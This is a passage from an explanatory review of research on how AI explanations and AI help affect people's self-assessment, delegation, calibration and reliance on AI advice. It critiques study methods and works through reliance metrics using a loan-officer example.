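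Next, the agents decided which of the four apartments to delegate. They did not see the AI's predictions and could not take an apartment back. Finally, they priced all four themselves, including the ones they had delegated. Delegating therefore saved no time, and the researchers could measure every agent's ability on every apartment. The agents received no feedback until the end.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
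|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Own accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overestimation | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €478,000 | €290,000 |
| Average error on apartments delegated | €130,000 | €92,000 |
| Average error overall | €335,000 | €184,000 |

(The figures for delegation and errors cover apartments whose characteristics the agents could see when they decided.)

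The agents who saw the explanation overestimated themselves less, mainly because they were less confident, since their accuracy was not significantly higher. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were also not significantly different (69%, compared with 64% without the explanation), so they seem to have revised their view of themselves more than their view of the AI.

The agents who saw an explanation still kept too many apartments. Their average error was €184,000, whereas the AI's would have been €114,000 if it had priced every apartment. Delegating more would therefore have reduced the error even if the agents had picked apartments at random. But more delegation explains only part of the improvement over agents without an explanation. If those agents had also delegated 54% of their apartments, with the same average errors on the ones they kept and the ones they delegated, their overall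 error would have fallen from €335,000 to about €290,000. The rest of the reduction came from smaller errors on both groups of apartments, which suggests that the explanation also helped agents choose which ones to delegate.

### Better choices or better predictions

The charts might instead have taught the agents how to price apartments. To test this, the researchers had each agent make one of the four delegation decisions without seeing the apartment's characteristics. The agent saw them only when predicting the price.

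An agent who has learned something about prices should do better on every apartment she chooses to price herself, including one she chose before seeing its characteristics. If she has only become better at recognising which apartments she cannot price well, this helps her only when she sees the characteristics before choosing. So if the explanation improves her results only in that case, it has probably not taught her to price apartments.

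On apartments that agents kept after seeing the details, the explanation reduced the average error by about €174,000. On apartments they kept without seeing the details, errors with and without the explanation differed by less than €1,000. The explanation did not change how much weight agents gave each characteristic in their own predictions, and it did not help them guess the AI's weights.

However, each agent made only one blind decision, and the direct test of whether the explanation's effect differed between informed and blind decisions was significant only at the 10% level. Agents who received no explanation made errors about €139,000 larger on the apartments they kept after seeing the details than on those they kept blind. For agents who received one, the errors were about €35,000 smaller on the apartments they kept after seeing the details. So most of the explanation's apparent benefit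 comes from how badly the group without one chose. Perhaps the details gave those agents false confidence, but a few very expensive apartments could also have distorted the averages.

### Hard and easy loans

The estate agents' improved calibration is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because people who are overconfident on average become better calibrated whenever they lose some confidence, whatever the reason. If the charts had merely made pricing look complicated, the agents might have lowered their estimates of their own ability just as much without learning anything about their strengths and weaknesses. Resolution, which measures how well people's confidence separates the cases they can handle from those they can't, is a harder test because a general loss of confidence does not improve it.

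The first experiment did not measure confidence for individual apartments, so the researchers ran a second one. They recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analysed the data of the 152 who had paid attention. The participants used six facts, such as income and loan purpose, to predict whether borrowers on a lending website had repaid their loans. They knew that half the borrowers had defaulted. One group first saw charts of the AI's general logic, this time with explanations in words as well. Everyone then went through 30 loans, five of them blind. For each loan, they decided whether to delegate it and rated their own chance of being right and the AI's.

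The main results of the first experiment held up, though the effects on delegation and accuracy were smaller. With the explanation, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.2 points instead of 11.8. People delegated 59.1% of the loans instead of 53.5%, and the share of correct predictions, counting the AI's on delegated loans, rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Again, the researchers found no sign that people had learned to make better predictions themselves.

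To measure resolution, the researchers used a pilot study in which other people assessed the same loans without AI. They counted a loan as easy if at least 70% of those people assessed it correctly.

| | Accuracy in the pilot study | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Difference | 34.3 points | 2.3 points | 5.2 points |

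People's confidence in themselves fell significantly more on the hard loans than on the easy ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that the explanation did more than discourage people. If everyone had cut their confidence by the same proportion, it would have fallen slightly more on the easy loans, where it was already higher. When people could not see the loans, their confidence fell about equally for hard and easy ones, as expected if people need to see a case to judge its difficulty. The explanation also increased delegation significantly only for hard loans. People's confidence in the AI fell by about 2.4 points on both kinds, so a higher opinion of the AI cannot explain why they delegated more.

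But the improvement in resolution was small. People's confidence differed by only five points between loans on which their accuracy would differ by about 34. On the easy loans, where people had already been too cautious, the explanation made them even more cautious, and a bank would lose some good human decisions as a result. The measure also depends on how difficult other people found the loans. An officer who is good at judging loans that most of her colleagues get wrong should be confident about them, but her confidence would be counted as a mistake in this analysis.

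A further control group would help show whether the explanation's content mattered. The bank could tell some officers that most people overrate themselves at this task, without explaining the model. This warning should lower their confidence and so improve their calibration. If explanations widen the difference in confidence between hard and easy loans by more than the warning does, they must give officers something besides a general warning.

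### Disagreeing with the AI's logic

The theory behind the experiments predicts that explanations lower people's confidence when they find that the AI reasons differently from them. In the second experiment, participants rated how similar the AI's approach was to their own on a seven-point scale. The researchers split those who had seen the explanation into two groups, with ratings above 5 in one and 5 or below in the other, and compared each group with everyone who had seen no explanation. Only the group with lower ratings was clearly less confident and better calibrated. The group with higher ratings was about as confident as people without an explanation, apart from a slight and statistically marginal increase on the easy loans.

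If surprise is what lowers confidence, the effect should depend on what the officer already believes. An explanation that confirms her approach would leave her overconfidence intact, even if she and the model make the same mistake about seasonal businesses.

However, the researchers did not assign people to agree or disagree with the AI. People who are unsure of their own approach may be less likely to call it similar to the AI's, and they would have been less confident anyway. A rating of 5 is also above the middle of the scale, so the "low alignment" subgroup included people who thought the AI's approach was somewhat like theirs. To test the theory properly, the bank could first ask its officers how they weigh debt, income and payment history. It could then randomly assign each officer to see the logic of either a model that weighs these facts much as they do or an equally accurate model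 that does not.

Disagreeing with an AI does not always make people doubt themselves. In Wan and colleagues' study of job centres, counsellors who saw a reason they disagreed with made more mistaken changes to the AI's ratings. They were looking at a specific person's rating, which they could reject. The estate agents and finance workers learned about the AI's general logic before the task began, when they had no specific answer to reject. This may have encouraged them to think about their own weaknesses, but neither study compared the two situations.

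### How much of the effect runs through confidence

*Knowing (Not) to Know* uses mediation analysis to argue that better self-monitoring caused the better delegation. For the estate agents, it attributes about 23% of the increase in delegation to improved calibration, and about 38% (95% interval 21% to 133%) of the reduction in errors on the apartments they kept.

The analysis of errors has the usual limitation that the mediator was not randomised, and it also uses the same price predictions twice. An agent's calibration gap is her confidence minus her accuracy, and both her accuracy and her errors are calculated from those predictions. An agent who prices apartments badly will therefore tend to have both a wide gap and large errors, even if her confidence does not influence what she delegates.

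The explanation also raised the estate agents' trust in the AI by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. By the same method, trust accounted for 31% of the increase in delegation, slightly more than calibration did. It did not account for the agents' better choice of apartments. So the experiment does not show that explanations increase delegation only by making people doubt themselves.

In the second experiment, the researchers used people's confidence on individual loans as the mediator, which avoids using the same predictions twice. Confidence appeared to account for the entire increase in delegation (104%, with an interval from 78% to 129%). But people rated their confidence during the same stage in which they chose what to delegate, so someone who had already decided to delegate a loan might have given a low rating to match.

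### Self-confidence when the AI's answer is visible

If the officer can see the model's answer, her self-confidence also affects whether she accepts it. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, studied this with 4,302 online participants, who judged whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw which words the prediction was based on. Explanations had a statistically significant benefit on sentences that people working alone got wrong, but not on those they got right. When people working alone were wrong and the AI was right, accuracy was 88.9% with explanations and 76.4% without.

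Genc and colleagues interpret this as self-monitoring, in which explanations help people abandon a mistaken first impression. But the people who saw the explanations never recorded a first impression, so the researchers inferred it from the majority answer of three other people who had judged the same sentence without AI. The result therefore shows at most that explanations help with sentences that people generally find difficult. Even this is uncertain, because the two estimated effects (0.83 and 0.31 on the log-odds scale) are too imprecise to show a clear difference.

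Explanations did not improve self-assessment in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overrate themselves. In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions in a two-step workflow with an AI that answered four of every six correctly. Some participants saw highlights on the passages that had most influenced the AI's answers. After each set of six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

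In the first set, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it accurately. Their final accuracy was also lower (45% against 61%). The measure partly builds in this result, because people estimated the score of their final answers, which they gave after seeing the advice. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. One accepts the AI's help and gets four, so her estimate is accurate. The other rejects it and gets three, so she counts as overestimating herself. The lower switching rate is therefore not clear evidence that overconfidence made people reject good advice, since underreliance can also produce overestimation.

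The highlights had no significant effect on people's self-assessment or reliance. Unlike the charts in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, they concerned one question at a time, and people saw them only after giving their own answer. Either difference might explain why they did not help.

A tutorial seemed to work better. It gave people the right answers to four further questions and explained any mistakes they had made. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their score and then took the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves also handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better afterwards, although this did not pass the study's stricter threshold for significance. But among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy dropped from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led these people to wrongly believe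 they were better than the AI.

Chance could explain much of this. People who do unusually well on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score, and people who do unusually badly are more likely to have overestimated it. On the next six questions, the first group will usually do worse and the second will usually improve. Large misjudgements also tend to shrink on their own. Measuring the tutorial's effect on these groups therefore requires the same before-and-after comparison among people who did not take it. When He and colleagues compared everyone's performance on the second set, neither the tutorial nor the highlights had a significant effect.

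Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to make people's self-confidence more accurate without explaining the AI. They first had 241 people predict other people's incomes without AI. Some participants considered why their answer might be wrong, some bet on their answers, and some began with a practice session that showed them when they had been too confident or not confident enough. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback both reduced expected calibration error, while betting did not. The untreated group rated their confidence as more appropriate than either of the two successful groups did, although it was less accurate, which suggests that asking people whether they know their limits is a poor way to find out.

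Ma and colleagues then tested the practice session with 117 people who made decisions with an AI's help. For each case, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. Those who had practised with feedback rejected correct advice less often, but they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often. They were also no better at reaching the correct answer when they and the AI initially disagreed.

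Underreliance may have fallen because people got better at the task, rather than at self-monitoring. The practice session included 20 cases with the right answers, and people who completed it were more accurate even before they saw the AI's advice (78%, compared with 75% for the AI). Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final decision after right advice as underreliance, so people who made fewer mistakes on their own would show less underreliance even if they treated the advice no differently.

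The practice did make people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, when the two disagreed. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, people who had practised made more errors than those who had not.

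## How AI help can distort self-assessment

The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* became less sure of themselves after seeing how an AI priced apartments. AI help can also raise people's confidence more than their competence. Suppose the loan officer asks a language model whether the shopkeeper's accounts look sound, and it produces three clear paragraphs about cash flow, seasonal sales and debt. She reads them easily and nothing in them surprises her. People judge how well they understand something partly by how easy it feels, so she may conclude that she now knows how to read a small shop's accounts. But she has only followed the model's reasoning, and she might struggle with the next shop on her own.

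*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to monitor their thinking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, which could also make the officer overconfident. Or she may judge her own knowledge correctly but overrate the model, and so expect too much of the decisions she makes with it. That would be a failure of system monitoring, although it would look like overconfidence if a researcher asked her only how well she did with the model's help.

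### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrated their understanding long before language models existed. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. This overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

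Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also have little idea what a complete explanation would contain, and little practice in giving one. A feature-based explanation might encourage the confusion about parts, because it hides how the inputs interact.

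Chromik and colleagues tested this with 107 people online and 40 supervised by a moderator over video. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how far each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table, participants described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for other applicants, and saw their results. They rated their understanding at every stage, and the online group also did so before seeing any explanations.

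| Average rating (1 to 7) after... | Online | Moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. So people had learned something about the model, but less than they thought.

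It is less clear that the explanations caused the illusion. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the later rise could have come from spending more time with the table. Nobody took the test without having seen explanations, so there is no comparison group. Writing a description significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent an average of 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 minutes in the online group. Online ratings fell significantly only when participants saw their test results, which would make most people reconsider their ratings whether or not they had tried to explain anything.

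### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025; journal version 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied how people assess their own performance when using a chatbot. In their first experiment, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) was open beside the questions, and participants had to prompt it at least once per question. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

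People who used ChatGPT on a test answered 12.98 questions correctly on average but thought they had answered 16.50. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.45 correct answers. In a statistical model covering both samples, people's tendency to overestimate their scores was about twice as large with ChatGPT.

The earlier sample was not an ideal comparison because it came from a different study. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 452 people, 245 using ChatGPT and 207 working alone. They also promised a bonus for accurate estimates, in case people in the first experiment had not bothered to keep track of how well they were doing.

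| | First experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 20) | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated correct answers | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

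In the second experiment, people who worked alone overestimated their scores by as much as people who used ChatGPT, and resolution was similarly poor in both groups. So the evidence that ChatGPT increased overestimation comes from the comparison with the earlier sample. The second experiment instead suggests that people's estimates rose in line with their scores when they used ChatGPT, leaving them about as overconfident as they would have been without it.

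Fernandes and colleagues also report that ChatGPT removed the Dunning–Kruger effect. In their model, someone with skill *θ* expects to answer this share of the questions correctly:

expected share = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Φ is a curve that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and the person's true share is Φ(*θ*). A positive *b* raises everyone's estimate. A *σ* above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern. With *b* at 0 and *σ* at 1.78, someone who gets 16% right expects 29%, and someone who gets 84% right expects 71%. The estimated *σ* was 1.78 for the earlier sample and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT. In the second experiment, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

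In the first experiment, weak performers still misjudged themselves more than strong performers did. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Skill also mattered less when people could submit ChatGPT's answers, and 59% of participants said they had relied heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they were doing.

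People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. They did not score significantly better or worse. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this result "really surprising". The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Both measures also rely on self-ratings, so the correlation could arise because some people generally rate themselves highly, regardless of what they know about AI.

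### Whose performance people were judging

The question at the end of the task began "Using the AI, how many...", so it was about the participant's joint score with ChatGPT. A wrong answer could reflect a mistaken view of oneself, of ChatGPT or of both. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the task, how many questions they and ChatGPT would each get right alone.

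| Average estimate | Before the task | After the task | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Person alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not measured (9.45 in the earlier sample) |

Working with ChatGPT did not change what people thought they could do alone. But they overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four questions, slightly more than they overestimated the joint score. Some participants evidently entered numbers above 20 for ChatGPT, but subgroups without obvious outliers had similar averages. If someone copies most of ChatGPT's answers and wrongly believes it gets 17 or 18 right, it is reasonable for them to estimate a joint score of 16 or 17.

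The timing also counts against fluency as the main cause. Participants already expected to get about 16 right before they had read any of ChatGPT's answers, and their estimate rose by only half a point afterwards. Most of the error therefore came from an expectation they already had, which answering 20 questions without feedback did not correct. The size of the error also depends on how accurate the AI is. With a model that answered nearly every question correctly, the same expectation would be an underestimate.

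In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews this research and criticises the popular claim that AI simply amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect. He proposes that researchers measure four things separately: what people produce, what they understand, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how they rate their own ability. AI can improve what people produce without improving the other three. He calls the resulting gap "metacognitive decoupling" and expects it to be smaller when people have expertise or outside feedback.

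The separation is useful, but the evidence for a widening gap is weaker than Koch suggests. He relies mainly on Fernandes and colleagues, whose second experiment found no wider gap with AI than without it. They also didn't test what participants could do afterwards without ChatGPT. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that did include such a test, with 994 students. Those who practised with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse when they later had to work alone. This is good evidence that students can produce better work while learning less.

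People may be more likely to mistake help for their own ability when they hardly notice the help. *Harder Than You Think* found, in eight experiments with 2,440 participants, that people judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to type or paste a prompt for every question, which may have kept ChatGPT's contribution obvious. A writing tool that completes sentences automatically could mislead people more about their own ability.

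### Handing over memory or judgement

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce mental work, such as writing a shopping list or asking an AI to assess a loan. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) varied which part of the work people could offload by giving them different levels of support for memory, judgement or both as they made diagnostic decisions.

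In Cheatle and Banks' study, confidence matched accuracy most closely among people without help. Those who offloaded judgement were overconfident, but those who offloaded both memory and judgement were underconfident. This reversal is hard to explain if easy answers simply make people feel competent. People who neither gather the facts nor weigh them may notice how little they have contributed, and so have little reason to feel confident even when the decision is right. The result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

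In *Authorship Drift* (2026), too, people's belief in their own ability fell as they wrote with a language model, while their trust in the model grew. They could watch the model do something they had expected to do themselves. Their self-assessment did not necessarily become less accurate, since some of them may have overrated their ability at the start.

### Students' awareness of their own reliance

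People can also misjudge how much they used the AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people had predicted they would. They expected it to save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. After using AI, people became worse at judging how much time it saved, and they used it more.

Ren (2026) studied this in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* with 342 Chinese undergraduates and GPT-5.4. The students answered each of 24 questions about logic, data or the credibility of claims twice. One group gave the second answer alone, and another could first exchange up to three messages with ChatGPT about each question. A third group could do the same but then had to give their own reason for an answer, say which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them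 reject its recommendation.

| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence | 68.4% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | −2.8 points |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT made students both more confident and more accurate, so their average overconfidence hardly changed. The reflection questions had a clearer effect, as students who answered them accepted fewer wrong answers. Better advice cannot explain this difference, because ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time in both groups. However, the students who reflected also spent about 18 seconds longer on each question, and the extra time alone may explain the difference. A group that had to wait for the same time would show whether the reflection questions themselves mattered.

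To measure awareness, Ren compared how much students said they had relied on ChatGPT with how often their final answers matched its recommendation. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two measures was 0.59 with reflection and 0.41 without. Because Ren standardised both measures first, this score shows whether the students who relied most also reported the most reliance, but not whether students as a whole underestimated their reliance.

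The published figures also contradict each other. In the condition without reflection, ChatGPT was wrong on 34% of the questions and students accepted 62.4% of those wrong answers, so they can have answered at most 13% of all questions correctly by rejecting its advice. To reach 72.4% accuracy, they must have agreed with ChatGPT on about 80% of the questions, but Ren reports 59%. The awareness scores depend on this agreement rate, so they are unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

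Bad AI advice can have far larger effects on confidence. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by French and Italian researchers in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying them to be accurate barely helped. The low accuracy suggests the AI got most of these questions wrong, so the result shows how far confidence can rise with bad advice, but not how often that happens in normal use.

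### Feedback on people's own use of AI

The officer might assess herself better if the bank regularly told her how often she had simply adopted the model's view. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people who practised fraction arithmetic. A control group had no AI. The others could ask a language model for guidance, an intermediate result or the complete answer, and later took a test without it.

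In a two-by-two design, some participants saw messages between exercises, and some could earn points for working independently. The messages described how much help participants had requested so far and what this meant for their skills, and encouraged them to reflect on their understanding. In the points condition, a correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 with an intermediate result and 1 with the complete answer.

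The messages made people less likely to request complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and more likely to answer test questions correctly (odds ratio 1.51). Someone who would otherwise have requested the answer half the time and got half the test questions right would instead request it 32% of the time and get 60% right. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

However, these outcomes measure what people did and how much they learned, so they do not show whether people came to judge their own ability more accurately. The benefit may have come just from practising more. The messages also combined personal feedback with a warning about losing skills. Giving another group only the warning would show whether people needed to see their own record.

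In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave people feedback on their confidence. In the first study, 128 people predicted strangers' incomes in 20 cases without AI, and learned whether each answer was right and whether they were overconfident. Over 90% were overconfident. In the second study, 159 people did the same and then judged 20 more cases, either alone, with an AI's advice after their own first answer, or with AI support that depended on how well calibrated they had been.

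Knowing that they were overconfident did not make people who continued alone more accurate or better calibrated. People in both AI groups were more accurate than those without AI, but only those who always answered first had a lower expected calibration error. Cau and Spano attribute this improvement to people adopting the AI's answers and confidence ratings rather than assessing its advice critically. Since those ratings were well calibrated, anyone who copied them would look well calibrated too. To test whether self-monitoring had improved, the researchers would have had to remove the AI and measure confidence again.

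Cau and Spano also found that people who enjoy demanding thinking rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate. People who readily consider evidence against their own views made more accurate decisions and showed less underreliance on the AI. These were differences between existing groups, so they don't show that training people to be more open-minded would have the same effect.

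Having people do more of the thinking may work better than telling them about their errors. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared three ways for students to work with a language model. A mode based on "future-self explanations" gave the closest match between what students thought they understood and what they did understand, but it took more mental effort. Students learned most, however, from guided hints.

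### Why some explanations reduce overconfidence

These results are compatible with *Knowing (Not) to Know*, where explanations reduced overconfidence, because the experiments differed. The estate agents and finance workers studied an AI's general logic before the task and then judged how well they would do without its answers. Fernandes and colleagues' participants received an answer to every question and judged their joint score with the AI. People who have seen only general charts must still work out the answer and may notice how hard that is, whereas people given a finished answer skip the difficulties that would have shown them what they don't know.

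Disagreement may also affect self-assessment. An officer who learns that a model weighs debt quite differently has a reason to question her own approach, but if she has barely considered the question, she has nothing to compare a smooth answer with. Koch similarly predicts that explanations which mainly add fluency will raise confidence more than calibration, and that explanations which expose differences between a person's reasoning and the model's will improve calibration. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied both disagreement and fluency. The finance workers who saw the AI's approach as unlike their own were the ones whose confidence fell, but nobody had assigned them to disagree.

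The bank could vary these factors together. It would again show each officer a model whose logic either matched or contradicted her own, but would now explain that logic in plain or polished wording, either as a general description beforehand or as an answer to each application. She would then forecast her score on ten new applications and assess them without AI. If fluency inflates self-assessment, polished wording should raise her forecast but not her score. If disagreement corrects that inflation, her forecast should be closer to her score when the model's logic contradicts her own, even when the wording is polished. The final test must exclude AI because a forecast of a joint score would again mix her opinion of herself with her opinion of the model.

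## Trust calibration: relying on the AI when it is right

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a model and how reliable the model is. A loan officer who knows exactly how good she is at assessing applications can still follow the model in the wrong cases if she misjudges its reliability, either in general or on the application in front of her.

### Trust in automation

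*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, attributes the idea of trust calibration to a 1987 paper by Muir, who called trust calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what a system can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) developed the idea into a theory of how people decide whether to use automated equipment. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because automation is often too complex to understand completely, people let trust guide them. They may then rely on equipment in situations it cannot handle, or reject equipment that would have helped. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, which roughly correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

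In this theory, trust can go wrong even when its overall level is right, so Lee and See also consider its resolution, or how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. An officer's trust has poor resolution if it is only slightly higher for a model that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 60% of the time. Lee and See also consider specificity, or whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations. For example, an officer might trust the model with salaried applicants but not with florists.

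Calibrated trust is of little use without some ability to tell which predictions to trust. Suppose the model is right about 75% of applicants. The officer knows this, so she follows 75% of its yes-or-no predictions, chosen at random, and reverses the rest. Her expected accuracy is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. Following every prediction would give her 75%. To beat 75%, she has to find the applications on which the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and override it only on those. Designers hope explanations will provide this case-by-case calibration.

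### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. The officer may distrust a model but follow it because she has no time to do the assessment herself. Or she may trust it highly because its output usually matches her own judgement, and still overrule it whenever it doesn't.

Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it was 0.43. This is higher than the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found for trust and agreement, but reported reliance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. People who reported more reliance also used the AI's explanations slightly more often, while those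 who consulted the underlying evidence reported less reliance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. It concludes that trust ratings show how people perceive a system, but not whether they can tell when its advice is right.

### Measures of reliance

Suppose the officer assesses 200 applications, and the model is right about 150 of them. She records her own answer first and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the model is. She therefore disagrees with 60 of the model's right predictions and 30 of its wrong ones. When the model agrees with her, she keeps her answer. Without explanations, she switches to the model's answer in 30 of the 60 disagreements where it is right and 5 of the 30 where it is wrong. With explanations, she switches in 42 and 11, respectively.

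| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 145 / 200 = 72.5% | 163 / 200 = 81.5% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer / first answers that differed from it | 35 / 90 = 39% | 53 / 90 = 59% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right | 30 / 60 = 50% | 42 / 60 = 70% |
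| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong | 25 / 30 = 83% | 19 / 30 = 63% |

The switch rate leaves out the 110 cases in which the officer had already reached the model's answer, but it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other two measures to do that. By these measures, the officer accepts more of the help she needs but also gives up more of her own correct answers.

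In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, feature-based explanations led people to adopt correct advice more often without detectably reducing how often they overrode wrong advice (their relative self-reliance). This is the desired pattern, but a fall in relative self-reliance is easy to miss because the measure uses so few cases. If a participant saw 12 applications, and the participant and the model were as accurate as in the example, the measure would use only about two of them.

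*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, but relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 0 to 33% for the increase and from 1 to 25% for the decrease. This suggests that examples made people more willing to follow the AI in general.

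When people estimate a number, they can also move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the officer puts the risk of default at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the model, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when her first estimate is close to the model's. If she starts at 78% and ends at 75%, her weight of advice is −1.5, although she has barely changed her estimate. Researchers also have to calculate the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice, because a high weight is desirable only when the advice is accurate.

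### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory can separate how well a person tells right advice from wrong (*d′*) from how readily she accepts advice of either kind (*c*). Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. With *H* as the share of right advice she accepts and *F* as the share of wrong advice she accepts,

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

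*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A negative *c* means that people are generally ready to accept advice, and a positive *c* means that they are generally reluctant to.

In the example, explanations led the officer to accept 132 of the 150 correct predictions, up from 120, and 31 of the 50 wrong ones, up from 25.

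| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (*H*) | 80% | 88% |
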